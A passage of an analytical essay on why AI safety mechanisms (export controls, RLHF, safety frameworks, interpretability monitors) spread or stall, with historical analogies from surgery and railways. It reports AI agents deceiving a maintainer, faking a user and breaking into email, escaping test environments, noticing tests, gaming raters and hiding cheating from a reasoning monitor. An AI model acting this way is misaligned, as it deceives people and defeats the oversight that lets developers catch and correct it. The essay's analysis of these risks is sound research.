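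The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster is right, the industry objected more because it did not want the requirements than because it doubted it could build the technology.

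Congress had not passed the act by early December. Supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, a common route for measures that might not pass alone. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version of that bill passed by the full House with one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. In November, senators were considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the final package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

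### Why denial found backers

Export controls and mutual restraint both depend on knowing where chips are and on the small number of companies that make them. The United States can deny chips to China without China's consent, with help from a few allies that make essential equipment. But to restrain itself, it would have to trust that China was doing the same, because, as in the two-developer game, a state that held back alone could end up worse off than if neither had tried.

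Denial also tolerates leaks much better than mutual restraint does. If China wants 100,000 chips and smugglers deliver 10,000, US officials can still count the other 90,000 as a success. But if both countries agree to stop training larger models and one hides 10,000 chips, it could complete the 10^26 run in 290 days while the other kept its promise. That might leave the honest country worse off than if there were no agreement, so mutual restraint needs much better verification before anyone adopts it.

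Escrow would also burden different companies than export controls do. Chipmakers lose sales under export controls and have lobbied against them, but American AI developers lose nothing when a Chinese competitor can't buy chips. Under an escrow, those developers would have to wait for permission. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to give up so much sovereignty today, and they aren't sure that it should. Export controls appeal to officials who want to win an AI race, while escrow appeals only to those who think the race itself is dangerous. So far, many more officials in government have wanted to win the race.

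Export controls might still prepare the way for an agreement on restraint. Chips built to verify their location could later verify other things, and a government that already tracks exports has part of a registry. Access to chips could also be a reward for joining an agreement. But export controls also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, and a world with two complete supply chains would be much harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain will probably stay concentrated for some years, so the opportunity may not last, but it hasn't necessarily closed.

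Governments faced a similar choice with nuclear technology. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or manage dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments for violators. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

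The two sides disagreed about when each would have to give something up, which is also the hardest question for a compute escrow. If China accepted inspections before the United States limited its own training, China would lose secrecy while the United States kept its lead. If the United States went first, it would lose its lead before it knew whether the inspections worked. One side still has to go first, though better cameras and secure chips can shorten the time it is exposed.

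Countries did later create something very like an escrow for uranium, with a clear custodian, asset and conditions for release. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. The agency owns the uranium, which is enough to fuel the core of one large power reactor. A country can buy some if it can't get fuel on the market and its nuclear activities are under the agency's inspection.

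This arrangement was easier to adopt because no country had to hand over anything it depended on. Donors, including the investor Warren Buffett, who pledged $50 million, paid for the uranium. Countries that use the bank keep their right to enrich uranium themselves. The bank insures them against being cut off, which is meant to make them less likely to build enrichment plants. An international pool of chips could work similarly, offering compute to countries that accept monitoring. It would probably attract countries with few chips, but the United States and China, whose training runs an escrow would most need to control, would have little reason to join.

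## Mechanisms that did spread: human feedback, safety frameworks and internal monitors

We can't tell from the five proposals alone what leads developers to adopt a mechanism. Even if all five were expensive, cost might not be the obstacle, because the mechanisms that did spread might have cost just as much. Three of those make useful comparisons: training models from human feedback, publishing safety frameworks, and monitoring a model's internal activity. All three came largely out of safety research, and many of the same companies decided whether to use them.

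### Human feedback

A programmer can't write down exactly what makes an answer good, but most people can pick the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses those choices in place of a specification:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request.
2. A person ranks them.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings.
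4. The first model answers many new requests, and training pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

The reward model gives each answer a score, r. For two answers A and B, the usual formula is

P(a person prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the scores until such predictions fit the choices people made.

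In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were looking for a way to teach AI systems goals that nobody could program. They showed a person pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot, and the person chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip.

OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022 to produce InstructGPT. Raters preferred even its smallest version to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% versus 41%). The extra training for the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, though the raters' time added to the cost.

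OpenAI would have had good reason to use the method even if nobody there had cared about safety. It also didn't need anyone else's cooperation, because it could add the new training to the end of its usual process. In November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained in much the same way. Other developers soon adopted the method or close variants, and some replaced many of the human raters with AI graders.

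A lab can use debate, like human feedback, without a competitor's consent, and Christiano and Dario Amodei worked on both methods at about the same time. But human feedback quickly produced a model that customers liked better, which debate has not yet done.

However, a model that pleases raters is not necessarily safe. When asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced more than GPT-3 did, presumably because it was better at following instructions.

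Raters can also be fooled. In the 2017 research, a simulated robot trained to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training from human feedback did not make a language model better at hard reading questions, but it made people who had a few minutes to check its answers about 24 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal.

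Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton consider human feedback a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people. Speaking as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%. He expects better graders to help for a few more generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, under control.

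These figures are one expert's judgement, and other experts would give very different ones. Christiano's example was a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub. When the project's maintainer got in its way, the agent lied, created a fake ordinary user to vouch for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email. The incident doesn't show whether human feedback caused this behaviour, because developers also train agents on tasks that software scores automatically. But both kinds of training reward high scores, which an agent can sometimes get by deceiving people.

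Human feedback is now used routinely. There is fair evidence that it reduces everyday errors such as invented facts, but no comparable evidence that it prevents the disasters its inventors worried about.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

Publishing a safety framework requires no new technology and little beyond staff time. Anthropic released its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set. Lawmakers then took up the idea, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

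Most of the cost of these promises lay in the future. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a developer $900 million. While dangerous capabilities seem years away, the developer might put the chance of having to pause in the coming year at 1%, for an expected cost of $9 million. Once its models approach those capabilities and the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost is $450 million. This makes it likely that many companies would make such a promise early and reconsider it as their models improved.

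Anthropic's framework consisted of if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched these safeguards on in May 2025, and some other companies have since built similar ones.

Companies were already loosening their promises by then. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it would still have to keep its own protections stronger than the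 competitor's.

Anthropic went further when it dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and it gave three reasons for the change.

The first reason was that the company had found it hard to tell when a model had crossed a risk threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

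Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet its strictest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged it "currently not possible" to protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers. RAND thought this would probably need help from the national security community. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was partly responsible, Firstpost reported.

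The last reason is the strongest. Ambiguous test results could equally justify more caution, and Anthropic did add safeguards when it was unsure whether a model needed them. But if nobody can yet build the required security, a company that promises to wait for it would have to stop until someone can. If it stopped alone, it would leave frontier development to its competitors. Anthropic could have written easier requirements and claimed to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

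According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the change, many close observers believed that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no developer's promises were worth anything. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post explaining the decision, accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A commenter replied that employees had described the policy in exactly those terms more than a dozen times.

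The replacement separates what Anthropic will do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company sets itself public, nonbinding goals and publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. One goal was to develop an automated way to find gaps in its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, at least as effective as a public programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. Because the company chooses and grades these goals itself, they can produce useful work but can't stop a release.

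Outside reviewers have begun to check the risk reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by three METR researchers, assesses part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They expect broader access under terms that Anthropic has since announced.

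### What a binding framework obliges a company to do

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its safety framework came soon after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not added the safeguards its framework required to stop such a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

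Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said that the extra safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, replied that the original wording did not look ambiguous to him.

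The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Several violations of SB 53 could cost a company millions of dollars, but a court would first have to interpret the framework that OpenAI had written.

This weakens the law in a way that legislators may not have intended. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor, since a developer only has to choose a plan, be honest about it and follow it. Under such a law, publishing a precise or strong promise is riskier than publishing a vague or weak one. Anthropic removed its pause commitment less than eight weeks after the law took effect. It did not give legal risk as a reason, and the two events may be unrelated, but a company's lawyers would have had grounds to recommend the change. A legislature could avoid the problem by writing minimum commitments into the law, but it would have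 to decide what they should be.

Frameworks spread because they were easy to publish and let each developer choose its own terms. The version that became law still requires developers to publish a plan and follow it. But the clause that might have stopped a dangerous model, which depended on each company's willingness to fall behind its rivals, became weaker.

### Does antitrust law prevent a slowdown?

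Companies that won't pause alone might agree to slow down together. On September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed this in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly replied favourably the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that would give subscribers less for their money.

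*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing its own progress for safety. As evidence that coordination began earlier, they cite the July statement in which employees of frontier companies described the pressure not to slow down alone.

US antitrust law gives AI companies a serious argument against agreeing to slow down. Competitors generally may not agree to limit what they sell, even when they believe the limit protects the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, and the court answered that an industry can't defend such a ban by claiming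 that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar claim.

The companies also have a defence, because four executives praising an idea in public have not necessarily made an agreement. If each company then changed its plans independently, the plaintiffs might have nothing to challenge.

Even a weak case could discourage an agreement, because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each. They would lose $600 million over a year, and the damages would be $1.8 billion, or $450 million for each company if the four shared them equally. A 2% chance of having to pay would give each company an expected cost of $9 million, which is more than the $5 million a year that each developer gained from joint adoption in the earlier two-developer example.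 Legal risk could therefore stop companies from signing an agreement they otherwise wanted.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman would welcome federal safety requirements but saw no need to wait for a waiver or new legislation before starting work. President Donald Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

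The law allows a company to pause on its own. In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time because its agents had again escaped a closed test environment. Companies can also lobby together for a rule that binds them all, since antitrust law generally protects joint requests to government. Even the plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption.

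A private agreement between companies about how fast to develop AI remains legally risky. Christiano says of the companies' work to improve algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A company that stopped alone would fall behind, but agreeing with its competitors to stop would invite another lawsuit. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to coordination, though the government could remove it with a waiver or make a private agreement unnecessary with a rule.

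One reason to make companies go through government is that they would otherwise set the agreement's terms themselves, and they stand to gain from those terms. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and observes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown that kept every company in its present place would suit the leader. This objection would apply even if Amodei's concern were entirely sincere.

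### From explaining networks to monitoring them

Interpretability research has also spread in a smaller form than its researchers first intended. Developers don't need it to make a product. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) explains that a company can build a capable model without understanding the mechanisms behind its abilities.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei compared the original goal of interpretability research to a highly precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Researchers would break a network into understandable parts and explain how those parts together produce its behaviour. Developers could then look for a hidden aim directly instead of waiting for the model to act on it. Amodei hoped that interpretability would reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

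On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted its focus to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, while tools that translate internal activity into text were working better than expected. Some of these tools already underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use.

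Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it could test. The team had learned from disappointing results earlier in 2025 with sparse autoencoders, a leading method for splitting a network's activity into meaningful parts. When the team used the method to detect harmful requests, it did worse than a probe, a much simpler tool that looks for a single pattern of activity.

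A tool that explains only part of a network can still answer a useful question. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced the change. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that went with this recognition, the model sometimes behaved worse, which showed them that their tests had been too reassuring.

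*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer tool that describes a model's internal activity in ordinary language. It trains two copies of a model together. The first turns the list of numbers representing the model's internal state at some moment into a written description. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about the original state.

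Anthropic used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. However, the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could help the second copy reconstruct the numbers and still mislead a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

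The full and partial versions ask very different things of a developer:

| | Full explanation | Partial tools |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed first | an account of the whole network | a reliable signal for one kind of problem |
| Demands on the developer | wait for the research, and perhaps hold back a model until it is complete | run the tool beside the model and investigate what it finds |
| Meaning of a clean result | the model has no dangerous mechanism | this tool didn't find one |
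| Use by late 2026 | none on a frontier model | audits before release, and monitors at Anthropic |

Demand for partial tools has also grown. Developers had been able to catch much bad behaviour by reading the reasoning models write before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Christiano warned that models already notice tests and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). After Claude agents attacked real people and systems, Anthropic had to find out why and explain it publicly. Its interpretability team worked on those investigations, including one into the UK test that Christiano described.

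Internal monitors are easier to adopt than a pause or an outside regulator because a developer can set them up alone and without delaying a release, but they still require staff and further checks. Suppose a model does 10 million tasks a day and seriously misbehaves in ten of them. A monitor that catches 90% of bad cases and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of the others would flag nine real problems a day, along with about 10,000 false alarms. The developer would need a second way to sort the alarms, or it would soon start ignoring them.

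Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic uses its monitors voluntarily, but without the assurance that nothing dangerous remains hidden. Cost and rivalry do little to explain why that assurance is missing, since researchers who had years of support from their companies couldn't fully explain how a model works.

Monitors could have the same problem as human feedback. If a developer trains a model to avoid being flagged, the model may learn to hide the flagged behaviour instead of stopping it. OpenAI researchers saw this in 2025 with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning. When they penalised the model for reasoning about how to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

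## What other industries show about which safety practices spread

Human feedback, safety frameworks and internal monitors are all less than ten years old, and a handful of companies made most of the decisions about them. Other industries have much longer records. Surgeons and railway companies had to decide whether to adopt new safety practices more than a century ago, so historians can say how quickly each practice spread and sometimes how many injuries it prevented.

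### Rogers's five attributes

The best-known theory of why some new ideas spread comes from the American sociologist Everett Rogers. According to eLearning Industry's *The Diffusion Of Innovations*, he began by studying how farmers took up methods developed at agricultural universities. He then compared hundreds of studies from other fields, such as medicine and education, and looked for features that successful innovations had in common. TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* lists the five attributes he arrived at:

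- relative advantage: whether people see the innovation as better than what it replaces
- compatibility: how well it fits their values, experience and needs
- complexity: how hard it seems to understand and use
- trialability: whether they can try it on a small scale
- observability: whether other people can see the results.

Complexity slows adoption, and the other four attributes speed it up. Adoption depends on how the innovation looks to the people deciding, who may be wrong about it. *Elements of Diffusion*, the opening chapter of Rogers's book, describes a health worker in a Peruvian village who spent two years urging about 200 families to boil their drinking water and persuaded 11. Local custom linked boiled water with illness, so healthy villagers saw no reason to drink it.

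Rogers later wrote that the five attributes explained between 49% and 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. But most researchers measured the attributes after people had already adopted the innovation. A farmer who has planted a new seed for five years will probably call it simple and profitable, partly because of that experience. In 1982 Louis Tornatzky and Katherine Klein reviewed 75 studies and found that only relative advantage, compatibility and complexity were consistently related to adoption. They wanted researchers to rate an innovation before seeing whether it spread. Otherwise, anyone explaining a past success or failure can nearly always find an attribute that fits.

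Safety practices are also preventive innovations, which people adopt now to avoid harm later. Rogers (2002), in *Diffusion of preventive innovations*, attributed the slow spread of such innovations partly to the delayed reward. The reward can also be invisible, because it is an accident that didn't happen. Suppose a precaution cuts a company's yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, the company has a 90% chance of avoiding an accident with the precaution and an 82% chance without it, so most companies that refused it would have no accident in that time to make them regret the decision.

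### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

On October 16, 1846, the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient during an operation at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Surgeons in Paris and London were using it by mid-December. According to *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013), almost every hospital in America and Britain had adopted anaesthesia within seven years.

Infection, the other great danger of surgery, killed as many as half of the patients who had major operations. In 1867 the surgeon Joseph Lister reported that cleaning hands, instruments and wounds with carbolic acid greatly reduced infection. Before he adopted the method, 16 of his 35 amputation patients died, compared with 6 of 40 afterwards. Yet twenty years later, surgeons at Massachusetts General still washed their hands carelessly and operated in coats stiff with old blood. Lister's methods took about a generation to become routine.

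Gawande considers and rejects several explanations. Surgeons had a financial reason to adopt both practices, since a surgeon whose patients survived would attract more patients and was more likely to get paid. Both practices also seemed strange at the time and were hard to use. For anaesthesia, surgeons had to build inhalers and keep adjusting them, and the wrong dose of chloroform, an alternative to ether, could kill. If anaesthesia had failed to spread, a follower of Rogers could easily have blamed its complexity.

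He sees two differences that matter. Everyone in the room could see the patient's pain, whereas germs were invisible and an infection appeared well after the operation. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's work easier, because patients no longer screamed and struggled, while antisepsis made it more unpleasant, because carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands. Anaesthesia had both advantages, so we can't tell from the comparison which one mattered more.

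Cost explains little here, and even less in a modern case that Gawande describes. In the community hospitals he visited in north India, staff kept fewer than 10% of newborns adequately warm, although holding a baby against its mother's skin costs nothing. One nurse had learned the technique in a class. But a slightly cold baby looks healthy, and if it later falls ill, the family has usually gone home, so staff rarely see the harm.

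Some of the surgeons' caution may have been sensible. Cognition and Culture's *The spread of medical innovations*, a response to Gawande, cites a review of ten years of articles in a leading medical journal. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 found it no better than what it had replaced, or worse. A doctor who waits will avoid some useless treatments. Lister's method, for example, included spraying carbolic acid into the air during operations, which he later abandoned as unnecessary. But surgeons were just as slow to start cleaning their hands and instruments, which did work.

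### Couplers and air brakes

Until the 1890s, most workers on American freight trains joined the cars by hand. A brakeman stood between two cars as they came together, guided a metal link into place and dropped a pin through it. Brakemen said they could recognise one another by their missing fingers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*. In 1873 Eli Janney patented a coupler that closed by itself when two cars met. George Westinghouse's air brake let the driver brake the whole train, so workers no longer had to climb along the roofs and turn a wheel on each car.

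Railways quickly put air brakes on passenger trains. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) reports that by 1889, about 92% of passenger cars had automatic air brakes, compared with less than 8% of freight cars. The same companies owned both kinds of car, but freight cars constantly moved between railways, while passenger cars rarely did.

An automatic coupler is of little use when the next car has the old kind. If 10% of cars have the new coupler and workers assemble trains at random, only 1% of the connections between cars have a new coupler on both sides. The share rises to 25% when half the cars have it, and to 81% when 90% do. A railway that converted its freight cars first would pay the full cost and get little benefit until other railways converted theirs.

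Agreeing on a standard coupler was not enough to get it widely adopted. Inventors had patented more than 4,000 couplers by 1887, when an association of railway managers chose Janney's type as the standard. The next year, his manufacturers waived part of the patent so that competitors could make compatible couplers. Still, fewer than a tenth of the country's nearly one million freight cars had safety couplers in 1888. Invention & Technology concludes that each railway was waiting for the others. A few states had passed coupler laws, but none were effective.

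Railways had a better excuse for delaying air brakes. In trials in 1886 and 1887, the brakes at the front of a long freight train took hold well before those at the back, which caused violent shocks. Westinghouse did not solve this until late 1887.

In March 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required automatic couplers and air brakes on trains in interstate traffic from January 1898. Each violation carried a $100 fine. If an unequipped car injured a worker, he could sue, and the railway could not argue that he had knowingly accepted the danger. By mid-1898, 68% of cars had safety couplers, and the railways won extensions until August 1900. Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction* gives official figures that put the share at 99.3% in 1910.

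*The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history published by the US railway regulator, lists casualties among trainmen. The table shows yearly rates calculated from some of these figures.

| Year | Coupling injuries per 1,000 trainmen | Coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 49 | 1.7 |
| 1894 | 35 | 1.1 |
| 1898 | 31 | 1.1 |
| 1900 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1902 | 11 | 0.6 |
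| 1908 | 11 | 0.7 |

The Act can't explain the whole fall. The first drop came within a year, before many new couplers could have been installed, and was probably due in part to the depression that began in 1893 and cut traffic. But the injury rate fell by another two-thirds between 1894 and 1902, mostly as the deadline approached and passed. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, notes that the new equipment also raised productivity and that railways had begun installing it after 1888. The law sped up a change that was already under way, and nobody can say how long the railways would have taken without it.

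The contrast between passenger and freight cars is strong evidence of a coordination problem, and the western railways are further evidence. Stanford University's *Corporate and Business Organization* reports that the Northern Pacific had air brakes on at least three-quarters of its freight cars by 1891. Usselman notes that common ownership made it easier for western companies to act together. But they also ran trains through mountains, where good brakes matter more, so stronger demand may explain part of their lead.

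However, most railways fought a common rule, which they should have welcomed if that was all they needed. They objected mainly to the cost. The economic historian Albert Fishlow later argued that they had been right to delay air brakes, because the brakes raised productivity much less than other improvements. Usselman replies that managers at the time did not understand the economic effects well enough to have reasoned this way.

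Accidents also cost the railways very little. Aldrich cites surveys from around 1900 in which only about half of worker deaths led to any compensation, which averaged about half a year's pay. The Act both set a common deadline and strengthened workers' claims in court, so we can't tell from its success how much each contributed.

Later laws provide clearer evidence of the effect of liability. A 1908 federal law raised the cost of a worker's death to a railway from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Between 1911 and 1921, 44 states made employers compensate injured workers automatically. Large companies then began guarding machines and setting up safety departments, which each company could do without waiting for its competitors. Deaths in the steel industry fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 0.13 in the late 1930s. Small companies paid about the same insurance premium whatever their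 accident record, and they improved less. New technology and a more stable workforce also helped, but the difference between large and small companies is what we would expect if companies responded to how much accidents cost them.

### Surgical checklists

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. Before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, the team confirms aloud details such as the patient's identity, any allergies and whether the patient has had antibiotics. The checklist is cheap, and it spread very quickly after Haynes, Weiser and colleagues reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009) that deaths had fallen by nearly half. Britain's health service started a national programme within weeks.

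Starting in July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared results in the province's hospitals before and after each hospital introduced a checklist.

| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
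| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, all in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Introduction | local leaders, training and visits from the researchers | public reporting, with no required team training |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance. The data fit anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so they rule out a benefit as large as the original one but not a smaller, useful one. If the observed fall was real, the checklist saved about one life per 1,700 operations.

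Critics blamed the way hospitals had introduced the checklist. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted that figure (The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). Interviews with 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists gave good grounds for his doubt. They showed that teams went through the list inconsistently and often recorded it as complete when it wasn't (Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues, 2014, *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*). David Urbach, who led the Ontario research, co-wrote the interview study.

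But Urbach and his colleagues thought their critics had ignored the simpler possibility that the checklist had never been as effective as the first results suggested. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), they pointed out that North American hospitals already did many of the things on the list. Earlier research suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths. Studies that count only patients whose checklist was complete can overstate its benefit, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die.

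Later evidence partly supports both sides. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found that deaths fell significantly in three-quarters of the studies from developing countries but in none of those from developed countries. The original eight hospitals fit this pattern. Deaths fell clearly at the four in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%, while the fall from 0.9% to 0.6% at the other four could have been due to chance. A checklist has less to add at hospitals that already take most of the precautions.

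Scotland is an exception. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a national study in which surgical deaths fell by 36.6% after hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement.

The checklist's developers also came to think the paper form was not enough. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists*, by Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, describes a twelve-part programme in South Carolina meant to change how surgical teams worked together. The death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, and rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's other hospitals. The 14 hospitals had volunteered for the programme and stayed with it, so they may have improved for other reasons.

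Even when staff do use a checklist, that doesn't guarantee that patients benefit. Gawande and his colleagues later ran a randomised trial of a childbirth checklist, with coaching, that covered about 157,000 births in India. After two months, birth attendants at the coached clinics carried out 73% of the recommended practices, compared with 42% at the other clinics. Yet the rate of deaths and serious complications was almost the same, at 15.1% in the coached clinics and 15.3% in the others. Poor compliance may therefore explain only part of the Ontario result.

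Ontario still shows how a rule can reward the wrong thing. The ministry could count completed forms, but it couldn't tell whether nurses felt able to correct surgeons. A hospital could earn an excellent public score even if its nurses stayed silent, much as a factory in Gujarat could file a clean audit without reducing its emissions.

### Corporate prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade shares whose value depends on a future event. If a share pays $1 when a product ships on time and trades at 30 cents, the traders collectively put the chance at about 30%. A company can use such a market to collect what its employees know but might not tell their managers.

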